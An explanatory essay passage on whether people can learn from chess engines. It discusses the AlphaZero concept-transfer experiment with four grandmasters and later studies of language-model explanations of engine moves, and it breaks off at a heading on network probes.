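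Every top chess player can prepare with an engine. In ChessBase's *We're flooded with information, the key is making sense of it*, Viswanathan Anand said the ability to understand a few things really well is probably what still separates them. Memorising also matters. The India Forum's *Why Magnus Carlsen Frustrated* describes a game that the grandmaster Arjun Erigaisi won with 40 moves of preparation, effectively playing from memory. Anand told Lichess in 2026 that a player who follows an engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is already 60% of the way to knowing it. The Soviet grandmaster Efim Geller reportedly needed about six months to learn a new opening, and Anand thinks it now takes hours, though the subtleties come later.

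Anand is less optimistic about arguing with the engines. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes his remark in the Lichess interview that people can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". A grandmaster may dislike a move the engine recommends, but the engine finds an answer to every line she proposes in support of her view. She might have persuaded a colleague by appealing to general principles, but they can't outweigh a concrete refutation.

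Some of this difficulty predates engines. Anand said on Conversations with Tyler that as a young player he often found the right move without knowing why. A player who disagrees with the engine but can't explain why may still be right about what she should play, because the engine evaluates a move as if it would also choose the moves that follow. If a move is 20 centipawns better only when White finds five difficult moves in a row, a person may do better with the engine's second choice.

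## The experiment that taught AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

The grandmasters who adopted AlphaZero's rook's-pawn advance chose what to borrow, and they already had words for it. People who study an engine's games this way may overlook ideas that chess has no words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero's network. They then showed four of the world's best players examples of these ideas and tested whether the players found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Their 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, has some further examples.

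### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues write H for human chess knowledge and M for the chess knowledge encoded in the machine. The two overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human concepts in the network, even though it was never trained on human games. Some knowledge is found only in humans, and some, written M − H, is found only in the machine. In the experiment, Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of M − H to four grandmasters.

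In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, one of the researchers, explains the gap with the Korean word *jeong*. It means an attachment stronger than liking but weaker than love, which is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim says she would have to teach her listeners a lot about Korean culture to convey the meaning properly. Similarly, a chess player might have to learn something new before an explanation of AlphaZero's move made sense.

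The researchers' main example of machine-only knowledge is AlphaGo's move 37. Kim says that people can perhaps explain it in retrospect, in pages of detail, but don't know how to generalise it. Go players now consider the move reasonable, though, so at least part of the idea has presumably become human knowledge since 2016.

A program could be superhuman because it calculates more, because it reasons in new ways with familiar ideas, or because it has ideas that people lack. Schut and colleagues set calculation aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". Calculation is hard to keep out of a chess experiment, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they succeeded.

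The researchers first looked for signs that M − H isn't empty. When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, it produces several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Using 17,184 positions, the researchers compared the activations for AlphaZero's games with those for grandmasters' games. They counted how many independent directions the activations spread over, a number called the rank. For instance, points on a tabletop have rank 2 even if we record three coordinates for each.

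In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, it was 6,771 against 6,544. Greater variety in the positions themselves doesn't seem to explain these differences, because the rank of the raw input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

This is only weak evidence of unknown ideas. AlphaZero's network learned from its own games, so it might well represent finer distinctions in them than in human games, whether or not a person could use those distinctions. The researchers used the result mainly to decide where to search, and concentrated on layers 19 and 23.

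### Finding a concept in the search tree

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, which they write as a list of weights called a concept vector. This assumption has worked in many other networks, but the method will miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way.

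The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. One version was rated 75 points higher, so its expected score against the other was about 0.61 points per game. Kim says both were already superhuman. An idea that separates them must therefore be one AlphaZero learned late in its training, and the researchers hoped such ideas would be complex and possibly new.

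In one of the positions they found, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line in each position and many lines that it rates lower or visits less. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations at each step of these lines. They write z⁺ for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one, and look for the vector v that solves this problem:

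minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

v·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The condition requires this total to be at least as high along the good line as along the bad one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights with any minus signs dropped. Making it small pushes most weights to zero, so the vector depends on only a few activations.

Suppose the layer had three activations instead of 16,384. After the first move they are (5, 1, 2) on the good line and (3, 1, 3) on the bad one. After the second move they are (4, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 1). A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so we require the good line's total to be higher by at least 1. The vector (0, 1, −1) meets this requirement at both steps, with totals of −1 against −2 and then 2 against 1. The absolute values of its weights add up to 2. The vector (½, 0, 0) also meets it, with totals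 of 2.5 against 1.5 and then 2 against 1, and the absolute values of its weights add up to only ½. The method would choose the second vector, which distinguishes the good line from the bad one by the first activation.

When a plan is meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality, because the concept should be weaker along the good line. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also compare the preferred line with bad lines that branch off from it one, two or more moves later. Each comparison adds conditions, which makes v less likely to reflect an accident of one position or to mix several ideas.

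Even so, the conditions don't guarantee that v represents an interesting idea. A vector that measured only how well White is doing would also tend to be higher along White's best line. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent known concepts, or ideas that apply to a single position, so they filtered the vectors.

### Removing what can't be taught or isn't new

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. The researchers search for prototypes, positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. As the student, they use the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The student has therefore learned chess but mostly hasn't learned this concept.

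They train the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and then test it on others. Since a student might improve after studying any good moves, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student that studied the prototypes improved considerably more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

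This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The candidates included familiar concepts and vectors that fitted only one position, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

Students that had trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students that had trained on random positions. The prototypes may teach chess in general better than random positions do. If so, only part of a student's improvement on a concept comes from learning that concept, and the same could be true of a grandmaster.

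The second filter is for novelty. The researchers reduced the activations from grandmasters' games to a set of basic directions, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from both sets. The novelty score is

error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions,

where the error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the best reconstruction. They repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set did better every time. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

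The score avoids arguments about whether a plan is new, which are hard to settle because any description in words will resemble something players already know. But the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions had an advantage. An idea can also be rare in grandmasters' games because they know it but don't trust it. The filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, which is weaker than showing that no human knows it.

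### Three phases and 103 answers

The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held a world championship title. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024), a Lichess blog post by the user jk_182, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues don't reveal which player got which score.

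In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, they got four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random. They count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, apparently including the phase 2 repeats, so each player faced about 24 to 32 different positions.

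The team never named or described any concept to the grandmasters, or labeled which puzzles belonged to it. Kim says the team left out verbal explanations because methods for producing them can fail, and relied on the players to work out the concepts themselves. The players wrote down their thinking in all three phases. Under the preprint's scoring rule, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

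| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which fits the preprint's final score of 44%, or 7 of 16. If the final score were 7 of 15, the gain would be 9 points.

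Each player studied a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Kim remarks that there were some concepts none of the experts learned. But only one player attempted each concept, so in each case one person failed to improve over a handful of puzzles, and another grandmaster might have learned the concept.

### One concept that a player learned and one that a player didn't

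In one puzzle for a concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned, White has to bring out a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, next to the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3.

AlphaZero takes an extra move to put the bishop where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place, but Black spends an extra move too. The only difference between the two positions is that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7. The pawn helps to shelter Black's king, and it does this less well from h6.

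The difference matters four moves later, when White lets Black take the queen. Players usually value a queen at 9 points, and White gets only a knight and a bishop for it, worth about 6. People normally sacrifice a queen for something immediate, such as checkmate. AlphaZero instead continues quietly, developing its other pieces against a king that has become hard to defend. White stands better after the sacrifice, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on h7 instead of h6.

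In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move to d2. The move helps prepare a later pawn push to b4, which gives up the pawn and opens the position in front of White's own king. Players learn to do neither without a very good reason. The grandmaster missed this idea too, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines called the queen move useful and the pawn push "not natural". The grandmaster's score on the concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

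The preprint also describes a concept that one grandmaster did not learn. He found the right move in one of its puzzles, a pawn push to g4, but missed it in another, a pawn push to a4 on the opposite side of the board. Pushing the g-pawn is a common way to attack a castled king, so a strong player might find g4 without knowing AlphaZero's idea. A player who understood what the two pushes have in common should have been more likely to find both.

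It is hard to say what the puzzles for the learned concept have in common, either. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term purposes, often to improve the placement of the pieces, but they say the exact connection isn't obvious. They also mapped its relations to named concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing material. Kim spent hours, if not days, trying to understand this one concept.

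### How much the scores show

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed level on three, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the seven that the published figure implies.

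A cruder calculation leaves out the three concepts whose scores didn't change. If each of the other ten scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise by chance about 5.5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but a sceptic could reasonably wait for a larger study.

The individual scores are even noisier. With 12 puzzles in each phase, a player who had a one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle and learned nothing would typically have two scores that differed by about two puzzles, so gains of one, two or three are unremarkable. The first grandmaster's gain is more impressive. If all 24 puzzles had been equally hard, the chance of that player's five correct answers all falling in the second half would be about 1.9%. The other three grandmasters together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

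Random allocation stops the researchers from putting the easy puzzles last, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and add that players may have done worse on some puzzles by overthinking them. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

The study had no control group, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. By phase 3, the grandmasters had seen a dozen or more puzzles where AlphaZero often preferred an odd-looking move. They may simply have learned to distrust the natural move and spend longer on strange ones. Schut and colleagues call this priming and accept that it could explain part of the improvement. They think elite players are less susceptible because such players already look for unusual ideas routinely. This is plausible, but a player who solved 0 of 12 puzzles at the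 start evidently could still have become more suspicious of natural moves.

The researchers included a control for the student networks by training some of them on random positions. They could have included a similar one for the grandmasters by testing each of them in phase 3 on an extra concept that didn't appear in phase 2. If scores on the untaught concept rose as much as scores on the taught ones, the players had learned something general about how AlphaZero plays. That would still be useful, and might even help them in tournaments, but it wouldn't show that any of them had learned the concept the vector represents.

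An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a nearly equal alternative scored no better than a blunder. The studies that scored Go professionals by how much their moves lowered their chance of winning did distinguish the two. In some of the chess puzzles, AlphaZero's move was much better than the alternatives, as in the position where only the queen's retreat keeps White's advantage. In others, a grandmaster's answer may have been almost as good.

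Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's move may be the worse choice for a person, who can also try to exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. Their preprint includes a drawn position where AlphaZero's move is poor in practice. A grandmaster who rejected that move could still have understood AlphaZero's idea.

### Did the grandmasters lack the idea or the calculation?

In the Lichess post, jk_182 doubts that the grandmasters were missing any concepts. Every strong player knows that luring a pawn forward can be useful. But to prefer moving the bishop to g5, a player also has to see that White can give up the queen four moves later, and judge that White is then better. jk_182 argues that people often notice a familiar idea in the position but reject it because they miss a critical move in the variations. If so, AlphaZero is ahead mainly because it calculates better.

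This could explain many of the wrong answers in phase 1, and perhaps the 27 that remained in phase 3. It doesn't explain the improvement very well, because looking at a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player much better at calculating. Priming could explain the improvement, though. If the solutions encouraged players to take strange moves more seriously, the players would calculate those moves more carefully and find more of them, without learning any new concept.

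The players' written notes could help settle this. If a grandmaster considered the bishop move in phase 1 and rejected it after a faulty calculation, jk_182 is right about that puzzle. If the move doesn't appear in the notes, the grandmaster probably never thought of it. If the notes from phase 3 describe the same plan in several new positions, that would be good evidence of learning. Schut and colleagues have published the puzzles but withhold the individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can't check.

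Readers had a different complaint in the comments on *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. CheckRaiseMate had hoped for an idea that nobody had considered central to chess but that would make immediate sense once people saw it, but couldn't find a common theme in the two example positions or see how to use the concept to get better at chess. CheckRaiseMate also asked whether something that nobody can put into words is a concept or only a random mixture of information in AlphaZero's weights. In reply, jk_182 suggested that the new concepts may be combinations of familiar ones and that more examples might make them clearer.

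Under the researchers' definition, a concept doesn't need a description. If studying some examples helps a player find the right move in others, the player has learned something from them. Another commenter similarly said that people may act on ideas long before they can put them into words. Chase and Simon's chess master could recognise thousands of patterns without being able to list them, so a grandmaster could plausibly learn one more in the same way. But when nobody can describe an idea, the test scores are the only evidence that anyone has learned it, and there are too few scores here to rely on alone.

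A description would also matter for teaching, because the grandmasters had to work out the common idea for themselves from a few examples. Kim struggled with that task for hours, even with the method's output in front of her. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, as Go professionals could with Leela Zero. They also think more time might have produced deeper insights.

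Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn ideas from beyond it. Kim says that coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching players at this level one new thing, so even a small gain from a short course would be remarkable. A club player has far more left to learn, but most of it is already in books, and she would probably learn little from an unexplained queen sacrifice whose benefits a grandmaster has to work to see. The researchers expect that other groups of players may need a different kind of teaching.

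## Explaining engine moves to beginners, club players and masters

The four grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment had to work out each idea from examples, without explanation. A club player could hardly do that and needs the idea explained in words. Engines can't write such explanations, and most language models, though fluent, play much worse than engines. In 2026 three research groups tried to combine engines with language models, and one tested the result on ordinary players.

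### Thirty students and thirty puzzles

Cui and colleagues recruited 30 university students, 25 of whom gave a Chess.com rating. These ratings ranged from below 800, close to beginner level, up to 2000. Each student tried 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics: ten without help, ten with the book's own solution on the screen, and ten with a description by o3, an OpenAI language model from 2025. The researchers rotated the puzzles so each one appeared under all three conditions.

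To produce these descriptions, Stockfish first built a small search tree with its best move at each of the student's turns and the three strongest replies at each of the opponent's. o3 then turned the tree into a short paragraph, so it didn't have to solve the puzzle itself.

The score is Stockfish's evaluation of the final position, converted into a chance of winning between 0 and 1. Perfect play would average 0.722. Cui and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the easier version, the opponent follows the main line. In the harder version, the opponent can choose among three replies, and the score comes from the reply the student handled worst.

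| Average score | No help | Book's solution | o3's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied replies**, all students | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| Rated 801–1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| Rated 1301–2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |
| **Main line only**, all students | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| Rated 801–1300 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 |
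| Rated 1301–2000 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 |

Against varied replies, the book's solutions closed a third of the gap between unaided and perfect play (0.094 out of 0.285), and o3's descriptions closed about a quarter (0.076). On the main line, the book closed 45% of the gap and o3 closed 56%. Players in every rating group did better with either kind of description than with none.

Cui and colleagues report a spread of about 0.13 in the students' scores. If that is the standard deviation between students, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The gains from having a description are two to five times that, so they are probably real. The differences between the book and o3 are no larger than the standard error, so either could be better. The rating groups averaged only about eight people, which is too few to say who benefits most.

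In one puzzle, White's queen captures a knight on d5, where Black's queen can take it. If Black takes, White's knight moves to c7, attacking the king and queen together, and White ends up a piece ahead. The book explains this in one sentence. o3's description is about three times as long and gives White's answer to several replies, but it tells the student to take a pawn on d5, where there is no pawn.

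o3's descriptions lost more of their value when the opponent varied the replies (from 0.604 to 0.513) than the book's solutions did (from 0.573 to 0.531). This is a little surprising, since o3 had seen those replies and usually covered them. Perhaps a student who has grasped that the knight belongs on c7 can adapt to an unexpected reply, while one who is following a list of moves loses her place.

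The students could read the description while they played the puzzle it described. Because the description told them what to play, a higher score doesn't show that they could find a fork in a new position the next day, and Cui and colleagues didn't test that. Even with the solution on the screen, the students stayed well short of perfect play, whereas o3 played the main line perfectly when given its own descriptions.

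### Why the name of a concept isn't enough

Cui and colleagues also gave 100 puzzles from Lichess to two OpenAI language models. Perfect play would have averaged 0.877. The stronger model, o3, scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of the concepts involved, and 0.813 with a description written from the search tree. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.195, 0.320 and 0.580 in the same three conditions.

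A word like "fork" doesn't tell the solver which piece to move, where to put it, or how to answer an awkward reply. Someone who can work all that out could probably have solved the puzzle anyway. The word may still narrow the search, which would explain why the weaker model gained something from it.

Turning the list into sentences didn't reliably help, because the writer had to supply the missing moves. In one puzzle, Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king, but both models, working from the concept names alone, recommended captures by the queen. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the descriptions this way, o3 scored 0.519, worse than with no help.

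More detail could also make a description worse. gpt-oss-120b criticised and rewrote its own description of the same puzzle over three rounds. The final version still gave the right capture, but it included a long argument that Black was lost anyway, even though the engine's lines leave Black well ahead.

A human player might get more from a concept's name, since it could remind her of familiar patterns. Cui and colleagues tested the names only on language models, which were poor stand-ins for people. For example, when the opponent's replies varied, o3 did worse than the students when neither had help, but better than them when both had o3's descriptions.

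### What beginners learn from an empty explanation

An experiment on forks and pins in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) did include new positions. A pin is an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Everyone read a page about the two tactics and then tried up to ten practice puzzles. The computer recommended a move after each mistake.

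Some participants saw only the recommended move. Others also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote both kinds themselves. Everyone then faced up to five new puzzles without help, scored by

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds).

Each puzzle needed two correct moves, so someone who solved it without a mistake in 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or 0.129. The group with real explanations averaged this score. The group with no explanations averaged 0.110, equivalent to about 41 seconds, and the group with empty explanations averaged 0.102, or about 48 seconds.

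The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between real explanations and no explanations was not. The introductory page may be part of the reason, since it had already taught everyone the tactics. Shymanski and colleagues also think explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, but about the same share from each group.

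The three groups were about equally satisfied, and people who received real explanations rated them no more informative than the others rated the empty ones. So a learner's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether she learned anything from it.

### Separating true reasons from plausible ones

Press and Golubev test a reason with an engine instead of asking a reader. They start from 100 positions in master games where one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it. From each position, Stockfish generates three sets of later boards:

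- Good boards come from lines that begin with the better move and keep the advantage.
- Bad boards come from lines that begin with the weaker move.
- Near misses come from lines that begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

A language model receives four good boards and four bad ones. It writes its explanation of the difference as a short program that returns true or false for any position. Press and Golubev then run the program on 24 new boards, of which eight are good, eight are bad and eight are near misses. The program should return true for the good boards and false for the rest, and its score is its accuracy on the set where it does worst. A program that gets every good and bad board right but only one of the eight near misses scores 12.5%.

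Any two small sets of boards differ in dozens of ways, and a language model can write a fluent sentence about each difference. The near misses help identify reasons that don't hold up. Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, once gave as its reason that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. That reason scored zero because it was true of every near miss. When asked directly for reasons, Fable 5 averaged 3.1%.

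Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, collects general reasons before it looks at the move in question:

1. A language model proposes a property, such as being ahead in material.
2. The method counts how often the property holds in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points.
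3. It keeps the property if the difference exceeds one point and the property doesn't largely duplicate one that it already has.
4. After 100 proposals, it explains a particular move by choosing properties that separate the good boards from the bad ones, with a preference for those with large differences in step 2.

With this method, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6%. The other seven models' averages also rose, though one gain was small enough to be chance. Without the check against the boards in step 4, one model's average fell from 17.8% to 1.6%, because a property can be good in general but irrelevant to the move.

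A score of 29.6% is hard to judge. A program that answered at random on every board would average about 35%, since it would get roughly half of each set right. But the boards in a set resemble each other, so a real property tends to be right or wrong about most of them together. A property with even odds of being right or wrong about each whole set would average 12.5%. Fable 5's direct answers scored far below either figure, so BinProp is clearly an improvement, but a player still couldn't rely on BinProp's explanation of any particular move.

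The scores seem to reflect real chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten properties, and the evaluators with higher-scoring properties matched Stockfish's choice of the better line more often (correlation 0.66).

A reason can pass the test and still be useless to a club player if it combines so many ideas that she wouldn't know what to look for. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 properties combine several ideas. One, "Concrete target with safe camp at material parity or better", covers winning captures, weak pawns, advanced passed pawns, trapped pieces and attacks on the king. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, found 30 properties, 20 of which contain a single idea, and averaged 29.1%. So it seems simpler reasons needn't generalise much worse.

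In one position, Opus 5's explanation is essentially that two of White's pieces attack squares next to Black's king, including an undefended square, while Black has nothing similar against White's king. A club player could look for this pattern in her own games.

Press and Golubev also adapted the method of Cui and colleagues to their test, where it scored 2.4%. This result supports the distinction between following instructions and transfer, because a plan made of particular moves is of little use in other positions. It doesn't show that the method fails at the task it was designed for, which is telling a player what to do in one position.

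### What fifteen titled players preferred

In Press and Golubev's study, 15 masters compared pairs of explanations by the same language model, one from a direct request and one from BinProp, without knowing which was which. Nine of them were FIDE Masters, a title that ranks below International Master. The 15 masters made 232 choices and preferred BinProp's explanation 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

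BinProp did better on questions where the masters were unanimous, with 74.6% of the choices, but there were only 71 choices on these questions and the interval is even wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%. The masters also tended to choose the explanation with the higher test score, 60.8% of the time overall and 77.5% on unanimous questions. Only the interval for the 77.5% figure excludes chance.

This is modest evidence that strong players recognise a reason that generalises, but it isn't evidence that they can use it. Masters should be better judges than the beginners who couldn't tell real explanations from empty ones.

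### A language model that plays like a grandmaster

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, which connects a small language model to the network of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check.

The researchers then improved the explanations in seven rounds. In each round, the system explained a position and the position after each of three promising moves, and another language model merged these into a fuller explanation of the original position. The researchers discarded the explanations whose main line had got worse and trained the system on the rest.

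Based on 32 games, QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697 on the Lichess scale for fast games, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, reached 2071. QUEEN was more reliable at recommending a move than at predicting the play that followed. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but its whole main line was free of serious mistakes only 68.8% of the time.

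Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts. A model may favour its own writing, but it also gave 3.30 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which plays about 500 points below QUEEN. The researchers think that when QUEEN describes a pattern that isn't on the board, the mistake can survive the merging and return in later rounds. Their filter compares moves, so a false sentence about a good move can get through.

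It is also unclear whether QUEEN's explanations describe how it chooses its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues looked at 1,000 positions with at least five good moves and found that QUEEN disagreed with Leela's network on 538 of them. As they argue, this shows that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's choice and make up reasons for it. But QUEEN could still choose its own move first and find the reasons afterwards, as human experts may often do. No human learners took part in the study, so we don't know whether QUEEN's grandmaster-level play makes its explanations any more useful to a club player.

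### When the main line is too hard to follow

A club player may understand the reason for a move and still be unable to play the moves that make it work. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how often this happens. He assumes that a player chooses between the two best moves and finds the better one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ is the difference between the two moves in centipawns and Δ₀ describes the player's skill. He sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. A smaller number means that the player can detect smaller differences.

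Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of finding an entire line. Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the alternative at each of eight successive turns, four for each side. A beginner would find each right move 62% of the time and the whole line about 2% of the time. An intermediate player would find the line 8% of the time and an expert 95%.

Barthelemy measures the difficulty in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of this chance. He treats 4 bits, a chance of one in 16, as roughly the most that people can comfortably handle. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the main line averaged between 6 and 7 bits for his model beginner, or about a 1% chance of finding it all. It was also usually above 4 bits for intermediate players. For experts, the lines were hard mainly when neither side was ahead by more than a pawn, but that was true of about 64% of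 the positions.

These players are formulas, and Barthelemy didn't ask real beginners to find the moves. The measure also exaggerates the difficulty of some positions. If two moves are equally good, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing the engine's move and adds a full bit to the difficulty, although the other move would do no harm. A main line can therefore be almost impossible to reproduce but easy to replace with another that works just as well. How much a club player loses by departing from the main line is what matters to her.

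### Why a weaker engine can be a better partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, came closer to measuring that loss. They teamed a strong program with a weak one and tossed a coin before each move to decide which would play it, with no communication between the programs. The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates Lichess players rated 1100, so the strong partner had to leave positions that a beginner could handle.

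The opposing team consisted of Leela and the same version of Maia. Hamade and colleagues tried three replacements for Leela on the other team. One was Maia with tree search. Another looked two turns ahead, taking into account that either teammate might make each move. The third was Leela with further training on team games.

| Strong partner | Score against Leela's team | Score alone against Leela |
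|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Two-turn look-ahead | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela with team training | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

Maia with search lost nearly every normal game to Leela but was the better teammate. Ordinary Maia did very badly in the same role, so weakness alone wasn't an advantage. The three replacements also won at hand and brain, in which the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays it with a weaker partner, he often makes an inferior choice because it suits the partner better.

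In the games with the look-ahead program, its own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, slightly more than the 1.16 lost by Leela's. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points a move while Leela's partner lost 4.21, which more than made up for the difference.

Much of the benefit came from setting traps for the other team's weak player. A version that only tried to trick the opponent scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its partner scored 57%. Both skills would be useful to a club player, whose opponents also make mistakes, but only helping the partner has much to do with making moves understandable.

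Hamade and colleagues propose that an action is interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. This is easy to measure and doesn't rely on written explanations. But it is a weaker standard than explanation, because a player may continue well from a comfortable position without knowing why it is good. The researchers didn't test their programs with human partners. The closest substitutes were 23 programs that each imitated an individual Lichess player. The look-ahead program significantly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23 as its partner.

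### The best move for a particular player

Whether a player should choose the engine's first choice or an easier move depends on how accurately she plays afterwards. Suppose the engine's first choice, move A, gives White a 61% chance of winning if she finds the three accurate moves that must follow and 40% if she misses any of them. Move B leads to an easy position with a 57% chance. A club player who finds each accurate move 70% of the time will find all three 34% of the time, so A gives her a 47% chance and B is much better. A grandmaster who finds each one 97% of the time has a 59% chance with A, so she should play it.

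A reader of Asimov Press compares this to darts. The triple 20 scores the most, but a poor thrower who aims at it will often hit the neighboring 1 or 5. He also says he wouldn't know what to do after playing a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

The right choice also changes between levels that look fairly close. Hamade and colleagues built a version of Maia with search for 1100-rated players, and it scored only 41.5% when its partner imitated 1900-rated players instead. They suspect it took risks to set traps that better players don't fall into. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which studies when a program should step in to help a chess player, found in a preliminary analysis that help for weaker players was strongly associated with a vulnerable enemy king. Help for stronger players wasn't, perhaps because they already know how to finish the attack.

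A coach preparing a club player for a tournament could reasonably explain an easier move instead of the engine's choice. But a player who always avoids positions that require three accurate moves won't get much practice at finding such moves.

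## What researchers find inside game-playing networks

A coach can explain an engine's move without knowing how the engine found it. Some researchers examine the numbers inside the engine's network to learn how it found the move. They are all weaker players than the complete systems, usually by a huge margin, so their work also tests whether someone has to match a skill to analyse it. But unlike a club player studying a grandmaster, they can read every number in the network, run it on a hundred thousand positions, and change one number to see whether the move changes.

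### How a probe works

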